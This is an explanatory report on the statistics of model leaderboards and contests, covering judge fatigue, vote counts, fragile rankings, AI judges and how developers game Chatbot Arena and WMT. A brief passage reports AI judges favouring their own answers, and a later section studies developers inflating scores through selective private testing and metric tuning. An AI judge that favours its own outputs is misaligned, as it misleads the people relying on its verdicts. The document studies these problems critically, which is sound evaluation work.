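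There is better evidence that markers are influenced by what they have just marked. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analyses 146,727 marks that 88 people gave over five days to English essays from a Chinese exam. An essay tended to get a higher mark if the marker had just given several high ones. Essays scored about 0.59 points out of 20 (0.13 standard deviations) higher when four of the previous nine marks were high than when only one was. The difference between nine high marks and none was 1.79 points (0.40 standard deviations), but only 0.2% of essays followed nine high marks. Experienced markers showed less of this effect. Drifting standards could explain part of it, because a marker who is lenient all morning gives high marks to consecutive essays even if no mark influences the next.

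In Olympic synchronised diving, a good dive seems to lower the next pair's scores. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, correlated each judge's score with the score that judge had given to the previous dive in the same round. The correlation was between −0.19 and −0.36 in six of eight events and about zero in the other two. These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Each round has only eight dives, and the pairs left to follow an excellent dive are worse on average, so even unbiased judges would produce a correlation of about −0.13. The pairs also dive in the same order every round, so if a weak pair happens to follow a strong one, the same coincidence appears in the data five or six times.

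An item's place in the sequence can also affect its score. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) reports on 136 tastings in a New Zealand shop, where the last of seven whiskies scored 8.59 out of 10 on average and the middle one 8.16. The shop tended to serve stronger whiskies later, and tasters liked those more. After the researchers adjusted for strength and age, whiskies still scored about 0.1 points higher with each later position, and position alone explained 4% of the variation in ratings. But the order wasn't random, and the manager who chose it may have put the best whiskies last.

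*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) avoids that problem by using all 120 possible orders of five items, with two people for each order. Average scores were close together at the start and further apart at the end, probably because people avoid extreme scores until they know the range. So a judge's first few verdicts may be less informative than the later ones, which is the opposite of what fatigue would cause.

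### What carries over to paired comparisons

Most of this evidence concerns marks, and pairwise comparisons should be less affected by judges' inconsistency. A judge who has become stricter thinks less of both outputs, so the change mostly cancels out. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that Chatbot Arena's voters grew harsher but the models' ranking stayed the same. Similarly, a brilliant answer in the previous pair should make both answers in the next pair look worse. Either effect could still change how often judges choose "both bad".

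Judges who become less accurate or vote without comparing the entries can bias the results as well as add noise. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) lists people in an image comparison who chose the left-hand option 96 times out of 96 and 90 times out of 90. Such votes only add noise if the software puts entries on random sides, but if one entry always appears on the left, they all count in its favor.

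More seriously, tired judges might stop checking facts and go by length or layout. Their votes would then systematically favour certain entries, and randomising the side each entry appears on would not correct this. None of the measurements above tests for it.

### What a 68% repeat rate means

An organiser can't tell whether judges have become less consistent without knowing how consistent they are to begin with. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports an experiment in which ten people compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, they repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but the sample is small enough that this difference could be due to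 chance. The 95% interval for the overall rate is about 57% to 79%, and should be wider because the comparisons came from only ten people.

Suppose each judge has a usual preference on every pair and votes for it with probability q each time. Two votes agree if both follow the usual preference or both go against it:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68

The solution is q = 0.8, so judges would vote against their own usual preference one time in five. If 60% of judges usually prefer A to B, A gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the votes, and its lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 42. A still comes first, but the organiser needs nearly three times as many votes to be equally sure of it.

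The true figure may be higher than 80%, because judges could also answer "about the same" and the researchers counted a switch to that answer as a failure to repeat. If 18% of the repeats were ties, as in the main part of the study, the judges picked the same side in 83% of the rest, which gives a q of about 0.91.

Alternatively, judges may have had firm views on 36% of the pairs and effectively chosen at random on the rest, which would produce the same 68%. In that case the inconsistency would come from the pairs, and more attentive judges would not remove it.

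### What each remedy can do

Showing entries in a different random order to each judge stops one entry from receiving most of the verdicts made when judges are tired, though it doesn't reduce the tiredness itself. Randomizing which entry appears on the left also makes it easy to detect judges who have stopped paying attention, because an attentive judge should choose left about half the time. Ten lefts in a row would happen by chance once in 1,024 tries. A short record is much weaker evidence. The 2016 paper on annotators flagged someone who had chosen left five times and right never, but an honest judge facing equally matched pairs has a one in 16 chance of choosing the same side five times.

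Session limits are meant to prevent tiredness. A listening test described in *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (2024) split 160 trials into four sessions of about 20 minutes, with short rests between them. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) presents software that divides a long listening test into smaller ones for different people. Both approaches seem sensible, though the right session length is largely guesswork. Since judges need a few items to learn the range of quality, each new judge should start with some practice pairs that don't count.

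Repeating some items without telling the judges measures their self-consistency. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a good design, in which eight people each rated the similarity of 41 or 42 pairs of chatbot answers. Each rater saw three of the pairs again at least 12 items later, with the sides swapped. On a five-point scale, the raters gave the same overall rating in 16 of the 24 repeats and were never more than one point off.

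Swapping the sides when a pair is repeated is important in a preference contest. Otherwise, a judge who always clicks left would agree with themselves every time, although swapping would make them contradict themselves every time. Three repeats are too few for deciding whether to reject a judge. If ordinary judges repeat their choices 68% of the time, about 24% of them will fail at least two out of three. Pooling the repeats from all judges and comparing early ones with late ones is better.

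Check items with a clear answer measure accuracy. The November study included pairs of identical answers, and the raters gave them the top similarity score 46 times out of 48. In a preference contest, the correct verdict on such a pair is a tie. *Effect of Language Proficiency on Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms* (2020) describes a stricter rule for speech, in which two of every 11 items were checks and the researchers threw out a listener's whole submission if the listener failed either. For translation, *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) used 12 checks per 100 passages. Judges saw a translation and, at another point, a copy with one damaged phrase, and the researchers checked whether the undamaged version scored better.

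Easy checks catch judges who aren't paying attention, but a tired judge may spot an obviously damaged phrase and still miss a subtle factual error, so some checks should be hard. The best arrangement is probably the one Robles-Rubio and colleagues used, which put the same 152 known clips in both the early and late hours of each recording. Any difference between the two sets of answers directly measures the decline.

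Timing records can reveal verdicts given too quickly to be genuine, such as one given 20 seconds into two five-minute videos. They also show when judges took breaks, which the organiser needs to know to calculate session lengths. They can't show whether a judge who has sped up is tired.

The last remedy is to add a term for time to the Bradley–Terry model. Simply adding points for a late position wouldn't work, because both outputs in a pair appear at the same moment and the points would cancel out. The term has to shrink the gap between them instead:

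log odds of choosing left = side bias + (1 − d × hours) × (left score − right score)

The term d is the share of the gap that judges lose per hour. If d is 0.2 and there is no side bias, an entry that wins 70% of votes at the start of a session wins 66% after one hour and 62% after two. The organiser can also let the effects of length and formatting change with time, to check whether judges rely on them more when tired.

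Early and late verdicts can be compared fairly only if the difficulty of the pairs doesn't change during the session. BASALT's software chose the pairs that would most reduce uncertainty, so the later pairs were probably closer in quality, and even a fresh judge would have called more of them draws. An organiser who chooses pairs this way should also choose some at random throughout the session and use those for the comparison.

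### An experiment on session length

An organiser could run one experiment to measure whether judges become less consistent during a long session and whether breaks help. Judges would compare chatbot answers for three hours, and a randomly chosen half would get a break every 20 minutes. The organiser would pay everyone for the full three hours, because otherwise the most tired judges would leave and the results would understate the effect of fatigue. The software would show each judge the pairs in a different random order, so that every pair appeared about equally often in the first and last half hour, and would include hidden repeats at both ends of the session.

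Suppose fresh judges get 80% of the harder check pairs right. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%, organizers would need roughly 1,100 early verdicts and 1,100 late ones. If each judge sees five check pairs in the first half hour and five in the last, that takes about 220 judges working without breaks, and another 220 working with breaks. At $15 an hour, the judging would cost about $20,000, roughly a third more than BASALT's judging cost in 2022.

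The organisers would then fit one ranking to the early votes and another to the late ones. If the late ranking had the same order but smaller gaps between entries, they would only need to collect more votes to make up for tiredness. If long or heavily formatted answers rose in the late ranking, tiredness would be changing which entries win, and the organisers could check the votes of judges who took breaks to see whether a rest every 20 minutes prevents this.

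## How many judgments a ranking needs and how easily it changes

The size of the winner's lead determines how many votes a contest needs. An entry that wins 70% of its comparisons stands out after a few dozen votes, while one that wins 51% may need tens of thousands. Inconsistent judges shrink every lead, which increases the number of votes needed.

### Votes needed to separate two entries

An organiser planning a contest usually accepts two risks. One is a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two entries that are really equal. The other is a 20% chance of missing a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of decisive votes, meaning votes that aren't ties, is then roughly

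votes = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × margin²) = 1.96 / margin²

The margin is the winner's true share of the votes minus one half, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that match the two risks. For an entry that wins 55% of the time, the margin is 0.05 and the formula gives about 780 decisive votes. If judges call 40% of comparisons ties, the organiser has to collect about 1,300 votes to get that many.

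| True win rate | Elo lead | Decisive votes | All votes, if 40% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 49 | 82 |
| 60% | 70 | 196 | 327 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,300 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 8,200 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 32,700 |
| 50.3% | 2 | 237,000 | 395,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. At BASALT's price of nearly $5 a comparison, the votes in the 55% row would cost about $6,500 for a single pair of entries.

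The two-point lead in the last row comes from a real leaderboard. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on Arena's rankings, lists Claude Fable 5 first in early September with a score of 1507 ± 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ± 4. Together the two models had about 99,000 votes from matches against all opponents, but settling which is better would take roughly 237,000 matches between the two. By Arena's overlap rule, six of the top ten models could have been first. One was a Google model in eighth place, whose interval was wide because it had only 5,125 votes.

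Such close contests are fairly common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) looked at 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. In six of those pairs, the winner took 60% or less of the decisive votes, and a typical pair of the six needed about 500 votes for 90% power. Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often means the organiser collected too few votes, and shouldn't be read as evidence that the entries are equal.

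Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before committing to a budget. In one example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 votes implies that the full study needs 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from 42% to 70%, so the pilot gives little indication of whether the full study needs few votes or more than it could feasibly collect. It seems better to decide how large a lead would matter to readers, calculate the number of votes needed to detect it, and use the pilot to measure the share of ties and the time per comparison.

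Published sample sizes can differ because they are based on different statistical tests. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives 617 decisive verdicts for a 55% win rate, or 1,012 verdicts in total if 39% are uninformative. These figures are for a one-sided test, which checks only whether one entry, named in advance, is better. That suits a developer comparing a new version with the old one. On a leaderboard either entry could be ahead, so the two-sided figure of 780 decisive verdicts applies.

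For a contest with many entries, simulating the whole contest is easier than applying a formula to each pair. The organiser assumes plausible scores, generates artificial votes from them, fits a ranking, and counts how often it matches the order of the assumed scores. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) describes such a simulation for 24 transcription systems, with 30 comparisons per judge. The simulation recovered the correct ranking 87% of the time with 60 judges and 92% with 80, so the researchers chose 80 to meet their 90% target.

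### Votes from the same judge

All these figures assume that each vote is independent of the others. But a judge who dislikes long answers will vote against a long-winded entry again and again, and their tenth vote on it tells the organiser less than a first vote from someone new. The correlation between one judge's votes measures this. For two evenly matched entries, a correlation of 0.05 means that two votes by the same judge agree 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for votes by different judges. That looks negligible, but it adds up:

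effective votes = votes / (1 + (votes per judge − 1) × correlation)

The 2022 BASALT contest had 3,049 votes from 65 judges, or about 47 each. If the correlation was 0.05, which is an assumption, the formula divides the total by 3.3 and leaves about 925 effective votes. Even this is generous, because the formula treats the judges as equally busy. If the busiest gave 305 votes, nine others gave 150 each and the remaining 55 gave about 25 each, the effective number is only about 480. (The true loss may have been smaller, since BASALT's judges saw many different pairs of players and one person's taste won't affect all of them.)

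Collecting more votes from the same judges soon adds little information. If votes by the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, one judge can never provide more information than 1 / 0.05 = 20 independent votes. BASALT's 65 judges therefore could not have provided more than the equivalent of 1,300 independent votes, however many videos they watched.

Small panels lose the most information when votes from the same judge are correlated. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI video generators, uses 2,696 votes from seven judges, three of whom cast 61% of them. At the same assumed correlation, the 2,696 votes are worth about 130 independent ones. The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling individual votes, as if each came from a different person, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The judges also used the scale differently, with one calling 5% of comparisons "much better" and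 another 63%.

For each match-up in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven judges read the same 20 pairs of stories. In 12 of 18 analyses, the verdict depended more on the judge than on the pair. When the researchers resampled only the pairs, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of the resamples. When they also allowed for differences between judges, GPT-5's advantage was no longer statistically significant.

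Several votes on one prompt can create the same problem, because they partly repeat each other. Lee checked for this in Arena's data and found almost no effect, which is unsurprising because few Arena prompts receive more than one vote. The check did not cover repeated votes by the same person.

### Resampling judges and items

To get honest intervals, an organiser can adapt the bootstrap so that it redraws whole judges and whole items:

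1. Draw judges at random from the real list, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before.
2. Draw items in the same way.
3. Count each vote once for every time its judge and its item came up together. If the judge came up twice and the item three times, the vote counts six times.
4. Refit the ranking, then repeat and form the intervals as in the ordinary bootstrap.

This method tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide, which is safer than too narrow. It works poorly with very few judges, because resampling the same seven people can't show how an eighth would have judged.

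Balanced assignment reduces the effect of differences between judges before the analysis begins. Each judge should see each entry, and if possible each pair of entries, about equally often. If one person judges most of the A–B comparisons, that person's taste decides which of the two ranks higher, and there is too little data from other judges to check the result. At WMT 2025, Kocmi and colleagues divided the work into tasks of about an hour. Each task had one judge and included translations by several systems, so a harsh judge lowered several entries' scores together.

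The organiser also has to choose between more items and more judges per item. Suppose the budget covers 1,000 votes, and votes on the same item have a correlation of 0.1. Five votes on each of 200 items are equivalent to about 714 independent votes, while one vote on each of 1,000 items gives 1,000. Adding items therefore improves the ranking more than adding judges per item, as long as new items are cheap to produce. The advantage can be small, though. In the story study the correlation was only 0.03, so having seven judges read every pair reduced the effective number of votes by about 15%, and new judges would probably have helped more than new stories.

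Some items still need more than one vote, because an organiser with one vote per item can't measure how far judges agree. WMT had two people judge every passage in its ESA evaluations. An organiser can use fewer votes by collecting one on most items and several on a random tenth.

### Many comparisons and rank clusters

A contest with ten entries has 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the organiser tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each pair is then tested at the 0.11% level, and detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,680 decisive votes instead of 780.

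Holm's method is a better choice because it gives the same protection and finds at least as many real differences. The organiser sorts the pairs from the strongest evidence to the weakest, tests the first at 5% divided by 45, the second at 5% divided by 44, and so on, and stops at the first pair that fails its test. Repeatedly checking one pair as votes arrive also raises the false alarm rate. An organiser who checks ten times and stops at the first significant result raises it from 5% to about 19%.

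WMT reports a range of ranks for each entry. The range extends up and down the list from the entry's own place, stopping before the first entry in each direction that differs significantly from it. In the 2025 English–Italian contest, four systems with scores between 78.7 and 79.4 all received the range 1–4. Each significance test used the usual 5% level. The 18 ranked entries form 153 pairs, so about eight pairs would appear to differ significantly by chance if all the entries were equal. They weren't all equal, so the number of false differences should be lower.

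Entries whose ranges overlap belong to the same rank cluster, and overlaps can form long chains. In the English–Chinese contest, the ranges run 2–4, 2–5, 3–6, 5–10, 6–11, 11–13 and so on, each overlapping another. WMT's rule therefore puts second to eighteenth place in one cluster, although the scores in it fall from 88.2 to 75.7 and the tests clearly separate the top entries from the bottom ones. An organiser should therefore publish each entry's range as well as the clusters.

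In the same list, the winner scored only 0.2 points above the runner-up, but WMT's test found a significant difference between them. It found none between the runner-up and an entry 1.3 points lower. The test compares two entries passage by passage and ranks the differences by size, so its results can disagree with the published averages. A result is easier to explain if the test and the published score measure the same thing.

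When first and second place share a cluster, the organiser can split the prize between them or hold a run-off with new votes. A run-off is worthwhile only if the budget allows enough votes to detect a lead of the size the first round suggests.

### Removing a handful of votes

Several researchers have asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change a leaderboard. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset changed the leader from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets like these affect the scores most because the Bradley–Terry model predicted an easy win.

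Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two entries, remove the votes that contribute most, and refit the ranking to confirm that the order has changed. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, but this method takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, so any organiser can run it before publishing.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the exercise in May 2026 and also tried flipping votes, which means giving the win to the other side.

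| Dataset | Votes | Removals, Huang | Removals, Oyarhoseini | Flips, Oyarhoseini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| Professional tennis matches | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

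Flipping a judgment takes a win from one entry and gives it to another, so it has about twice the effect of removing the judgment. This explains why the same search needed only three flips but five removals.

The difference between two removals and five most likely comes from the searches, since both studies analysed the same votes and counted ties in the same way. Each search found a set of votes whose removal changed the ranking, but neither guarantees that no smaller set exists. Two removals were enough, so five can't be the minimum. The figure of 179 for WebDev Arena is also too high, since Huang and colleagues found a set of 18. These counts are best read as upper limits on how stable a ranking is.

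Removing a whole model can change the ranking more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model in the Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. An organiser who retires an old entry should therefore hide it from the list but keep its votes when fitting the ranking.

### Why the expert benchmark was steadier

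MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions judged mostly by graduate students. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 votes, or 2.7% of the total, far more than in any of the public chatbot arenas. Huang and colleagues credit the expert judges and the carefully designed questions.

Both may have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. MT-Bench ranked only six models, while the Arena dataset had 64, and its top two were versions of the same model. A ranking is hard to overturn when its leader is far ahead, whoever the judges are. In a version of MT-Bench with an AI judge, changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.7%, so human expertise can't be the whole explanation.

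Another reason, according to Lee, is that curated questions produce larger margins between models. The paper's figures don't support this well. The median winner took 78.5% of votes on MT-Bench and 82.1% on Arena, and about a fifth of the pairs were close on both. An organiser could separate the explanations by having experts and volunteers judge the same six models on both sets of questions.

### When intervals must separate

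Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, which counts a swap only if the overtaking model's whole interval ends up above the other's. Meeting this test took about 13 times as many changes to the data on average. They compared the two tests at a different place in each ranking, not at the top. In the Arena data, swapping 22nd and 23rd place took two removals, and separating the two models' intervals in the new order took 19.

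Suppose A leads B by 1 point and each score has an interval of plus or minus 5 points. B passes A if the gap shifts by just over 1 point in B's favor. For B's interval to sit entirely above A's, the gap has to shift by more than 11 points, because B must make up the 1-point deficit and then lead by more than 10.

However, publishing ranks based on intervals doesn't always make a leaderboard steadier. Huang and colleagues counted how many votes had to be removed to change the group of models tied for first. With interval-based ranks, the number rose from 2 to 29 for Chatbot Arena but fell from 61 to 25 for Search Arena, which compares chatbots that search the web. A model belongs to the top group if its interval overlaps the leader's, so a few votes can change the group when an interval barely overlaps or barely misses.

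### Bad luck and the worst case

The two votes out of 57,477 were the most damaging that a search could find. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the Arena votes (about 575) at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the leader stayed the same in all 100.

Even 77% is low, which implies that the lead was small. Removing a random 1% of votes shifts a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty. If a shift that small changed the leader 23% of the time, the lead must have been only about 7% of its standard error. A new sample of the same size would have put the other GPT-4 version first almost half the time. The top two were effectively tied, and a confidence interval for the gap would have shown this without searching for influential votes.

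A secure result can also look fragile in the worst case. Suppose two entries meet a million times and A wins 505,000. That lead is ten times its standard error, too large to plausibly be chance. But removing 10,001 of A's wins, about 1% of all votes, would put B ahead. Collecting more votes reduces sampling error but barely changes the percentage an opponent would have to remove. The worst case therefore matters most when somebody might cast false votes on purpose, or when a small group of unusual judges could account for the whole lead.

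The search is still useful for finding votes to read. Huang and colleagues had an AI model review the two votes that decided the Arena lead, and it rated both as untypical of most users' preferences. An organiser who finds such votes should check them for mistakes but not delete them just for being influential, since deleting votes after seeing which entry benefits would be a form of rigging.

### Using AI judges to stretch the budget

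AI judges are cheap enough to compare every pair of entries on every item, but their rankings can differ a good deal from people's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five AI judges compare 22 models on 750 prompts. They then simulated a common shortcut, comparing every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. With one of the judges, the resulting rankings ordered, on average, about 74% of model pairs the same way as Arena's human ranking, with a range of 66% to 79% depending on the anchor.

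The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those results don't help rank the models it beat. A human-judged contest that uses an anchor would waste votes in the same way, so a mid-ranked entry is a better anchor.

An organiser can combine many AI verdicts with a few human ones by a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = human result on a sample + w × (AI result on all items − AI result on the sample)

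Suppose an AI judge compares A and B on 10,000 items and prefers A on 58% of them. People judge a random 500 of the same items and prefer A on 52%, while the AI judge prefers A on 57% of those 500. With w set to 1, the estimate is 52 + (58 − 57) = 53%. The AI judge's five-point bias towards A is in both the 58% and the 57%, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out.

The best value of w depends on how often the AI judge agrees with a person. When the votes split about evenly and AI verdicts are plentiful, the best value is twice the agreement rate minus one.

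| AI agrees with a human judge | Best w | What 500 human votes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 557 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 781 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1,389 |

OpenAI's grader for GDPval agreed with practitioners 66% of the time. If the judgments had been simple two-way votes, using the grader would have helped only as much as collecting about 11% more human votes. Setting w to 1 at that level of agreement would make the estimate worse than ignoring the AI judge, with 500 human votes giving only as much information as about 370 would alone. The practitioners agreed with each other only 71% of the time, which limits how well any program could predict one person's vote. AI judges therefore save the fewest human votes on tasks where people disagree most, which include many of the tasks that need human judges.

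The correction also works only if people judge a random sample and the organiser applies it separately to each pair of entries. An AI judge may favour one company's style, and an average correction across all entries would leave that bias in place.

Organizers can check whether judges prefer their own answers, a bias Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes a thorough test for this in medicine, in which eight models answered 620 questions and each then ranked all eight answers. By the paper's calculation, about 114 comparisons are enough to detect a judge that prefers its own answer 65% of the time. Detecting a 52% preference with the same power would take about 6,600, although a bias that small could still reorder closely matched entries.

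### The automatic ranking at WMT 2025

Entrants can also train their systems to score well with an automatic judge. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published an automatic ranking, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, before the human results were ready. For most languages, it averaged five measures, two from AI judges (GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A) and three from programs trained to predict human scores. They warned that the ranking might favour systems tuned on such measures.

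The automatic ranking put a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later judged. Human judges placed it in the top cluster for only three of those 15: Czech to Ukrainian, English to Italian and English to Korean. They placed it between 8th and 12th for Japanese and between 11th and 16th for Egyptian Arabic. Its developers had trained it using measures closely related to two of the five in the automatic ranking, which probably raised its position there. The judges preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, placing it in the top cluster for 14 of the 16 pairs.

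Averaging several measures didn't prevent the error, and for Egyptian Arabic it seems to have made the ranking worse. The five systems GPT-4.1 scored highest were also the five AI systems people ranked highest, but the combined ranking had put them between 8th and 15th. GPT-4.1 still greatly overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT, scoring it 75.0, just below DeepSeek-V3's 75.7. Human judges gave the two systems 3.2 and 56.8. An organiser should check each automatic judge against human verdicts before combining the judges' scores.

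Systems whose automatic rank was too low for human evaluation kept that rank as their official result, so human judges might never see an entry that the automatic scoring underrated. Sending the judges a few randomly chosen low-ranked entries would show how often this happens.

AI can also help human judges directly. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, GPT-4 highlighted possible errors before a translator corrected the highlights and gave a score. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, mostly because there were over three times as many marks. The time per passage fell only from 58 seconds to 52. Skipping passages in which the AI found no errors saved more, up to 24% of the budget, and hardly changed the ranking.

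The translators gave lower scores than judges who worked without the highlights, averaging 76.7 compared with 81.8, though they did not accept the highlights blindly. They also agreed with each other more, partly because they all started from the same highlights. These scores may be good enough for a ranking, but an organiser who wants to correct an AI judge's bias needs verdicts from people who haven't seen the AI's output.

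## How competitors raise their scores without improving

Nearly all the ranking errors described so far could happen even if every competitor were honest. But a high place brings publicity and customers, so some competitors will try to raise their scores any way they can. The scripts that won BASALT in 2022 were a mild case, since GoUp's program did build the houses. A developer can also gain points without improving at all, by publishing only the luckiest of many attempts, entering a special version that customers can't get, making answers look better than they are, or arranging false votes.

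### Publishing only the best of many tries

Suppose a company privately enters 27 equally good versions of a chatbot. Each version's score has a standard error of 10 Elo points, roughly what a thousand votes give. Some scores will be too high by chance and others too low, and the highest will be about 20 points above the true value on average. If the company publishes only that one, it gains about 20 points without having a better chatbot.

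| Equally good versions tested | Average lucky gain, standard error 10 | Average lucky gain, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

The first few extra versions raise the score most, and going from 10 versions to 50 adds only seven points. Halving the standard error halves the gain from extra versions, but it takes four times as many votes.

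The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, whose researchers mostly worked at Cohere, one of the companies on the leaderboard. They combined records of 2 million Chatbot Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models in private testing, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site in early 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta had 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for image questions. Developers saw the private results and could choose which version to release, and the other versions' scores were never published.

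The researchers couldn't see Meta's private scores, so they ran an experiment with Cohere's models. They entered the same small model twice under different names, without telling Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

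The intervals around these scores extended about 20 to 30 points either way. Two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four, so the first result is ordinary noise. This supports the paper's point that a company that can pick the higher of two noisy scores will on average publish one that is too high. The 38-point gap would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did like one of the two larger versions more than the other.

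### Unequal votes and removals

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. Appearing more often doesn't raise a model's score directly, but a company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt that visitors send to that model, and some of those prompts are used again later. In the sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

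To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much Arena data they used. An AI judge compared each version's answers to ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the one with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, all three scored between 64% and 67%, and the version without Arena data did best.

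The researchers conclude that the training taught the model to do well on Arena and little else. They may be right, but MMLU is a poor check because it is a multiple-choice test. A model that had become better at writing helpful answers in general would also score higher on ArenaHard and no higher on MMLU.

Arena also removed models unevenly, though less so, dropping 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of the rest. In all, it had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, while its official list of retired models had only 47. Removing models can distort the ranking when the mix of questions changes. In a simulation with four models, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another. If D was removed before the second kind became common, B kept the credit for its early wins and never faced D on the tasks where D was stronger. The final ranking differed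 from the one produced when all four models stayed.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the findings.

| Criticism, as LMArena put it | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can raise a score by over 100 points | That comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive |
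| The same model can get substantially different scores | The confidence intervals overlap |
| Big labs get preferential treatment | Any developer can test as many versions as the site has room for. Cohere tested nine in early 2025, counting models that handle images |
| The testing policy was unstated | It has been public since March 2024 |
| Open-source models account for 8.8% | Open models account for 40.9% |
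| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used 500 fixed prompts, an AI judge and no human votes |

LMArena is right about the 100 points. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The first gain requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27, and neither standard deviation came from Arena's votes. LMArena's own estimate of 11 points is close to the figure in the table of lucky gains for 50 versions with a standard error of 5. A gain of 11 points would still have changed the order of many neighbouring models.

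The disagreement about open models is mostly about definitions. The paper counts fully open-source models separately from those whose makers publish only the weights. Its figures for the two groups are 8.9% and 29.7% of the data, which add up to nearly the share LMArena reports.

Fairness is harder to judge, because some of the gain from private testing is real. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 10. The top scorer will score about 36 points above the average version. About 25 of those points are real and 11 are luck, and fresh votes will remove only the luck. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a public statement that The Decoder reported, it called optimising for millions of people's preferences in this way "a positive thing".

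A developer that tests several versions of a model and chooses which to enter has an advantage over a rival that tests only one. The rival could rank lower even if its models are better on average. Allowing such testing seems reasonable as a service to developers, but letting everyone do it doesn't remove the advantage if only large companies can afford to train dozens of candidates.

### What Arena has changed

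In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Under a broader rule introduced in September 2025, Arena labels the score of any anonymously tested model "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release.

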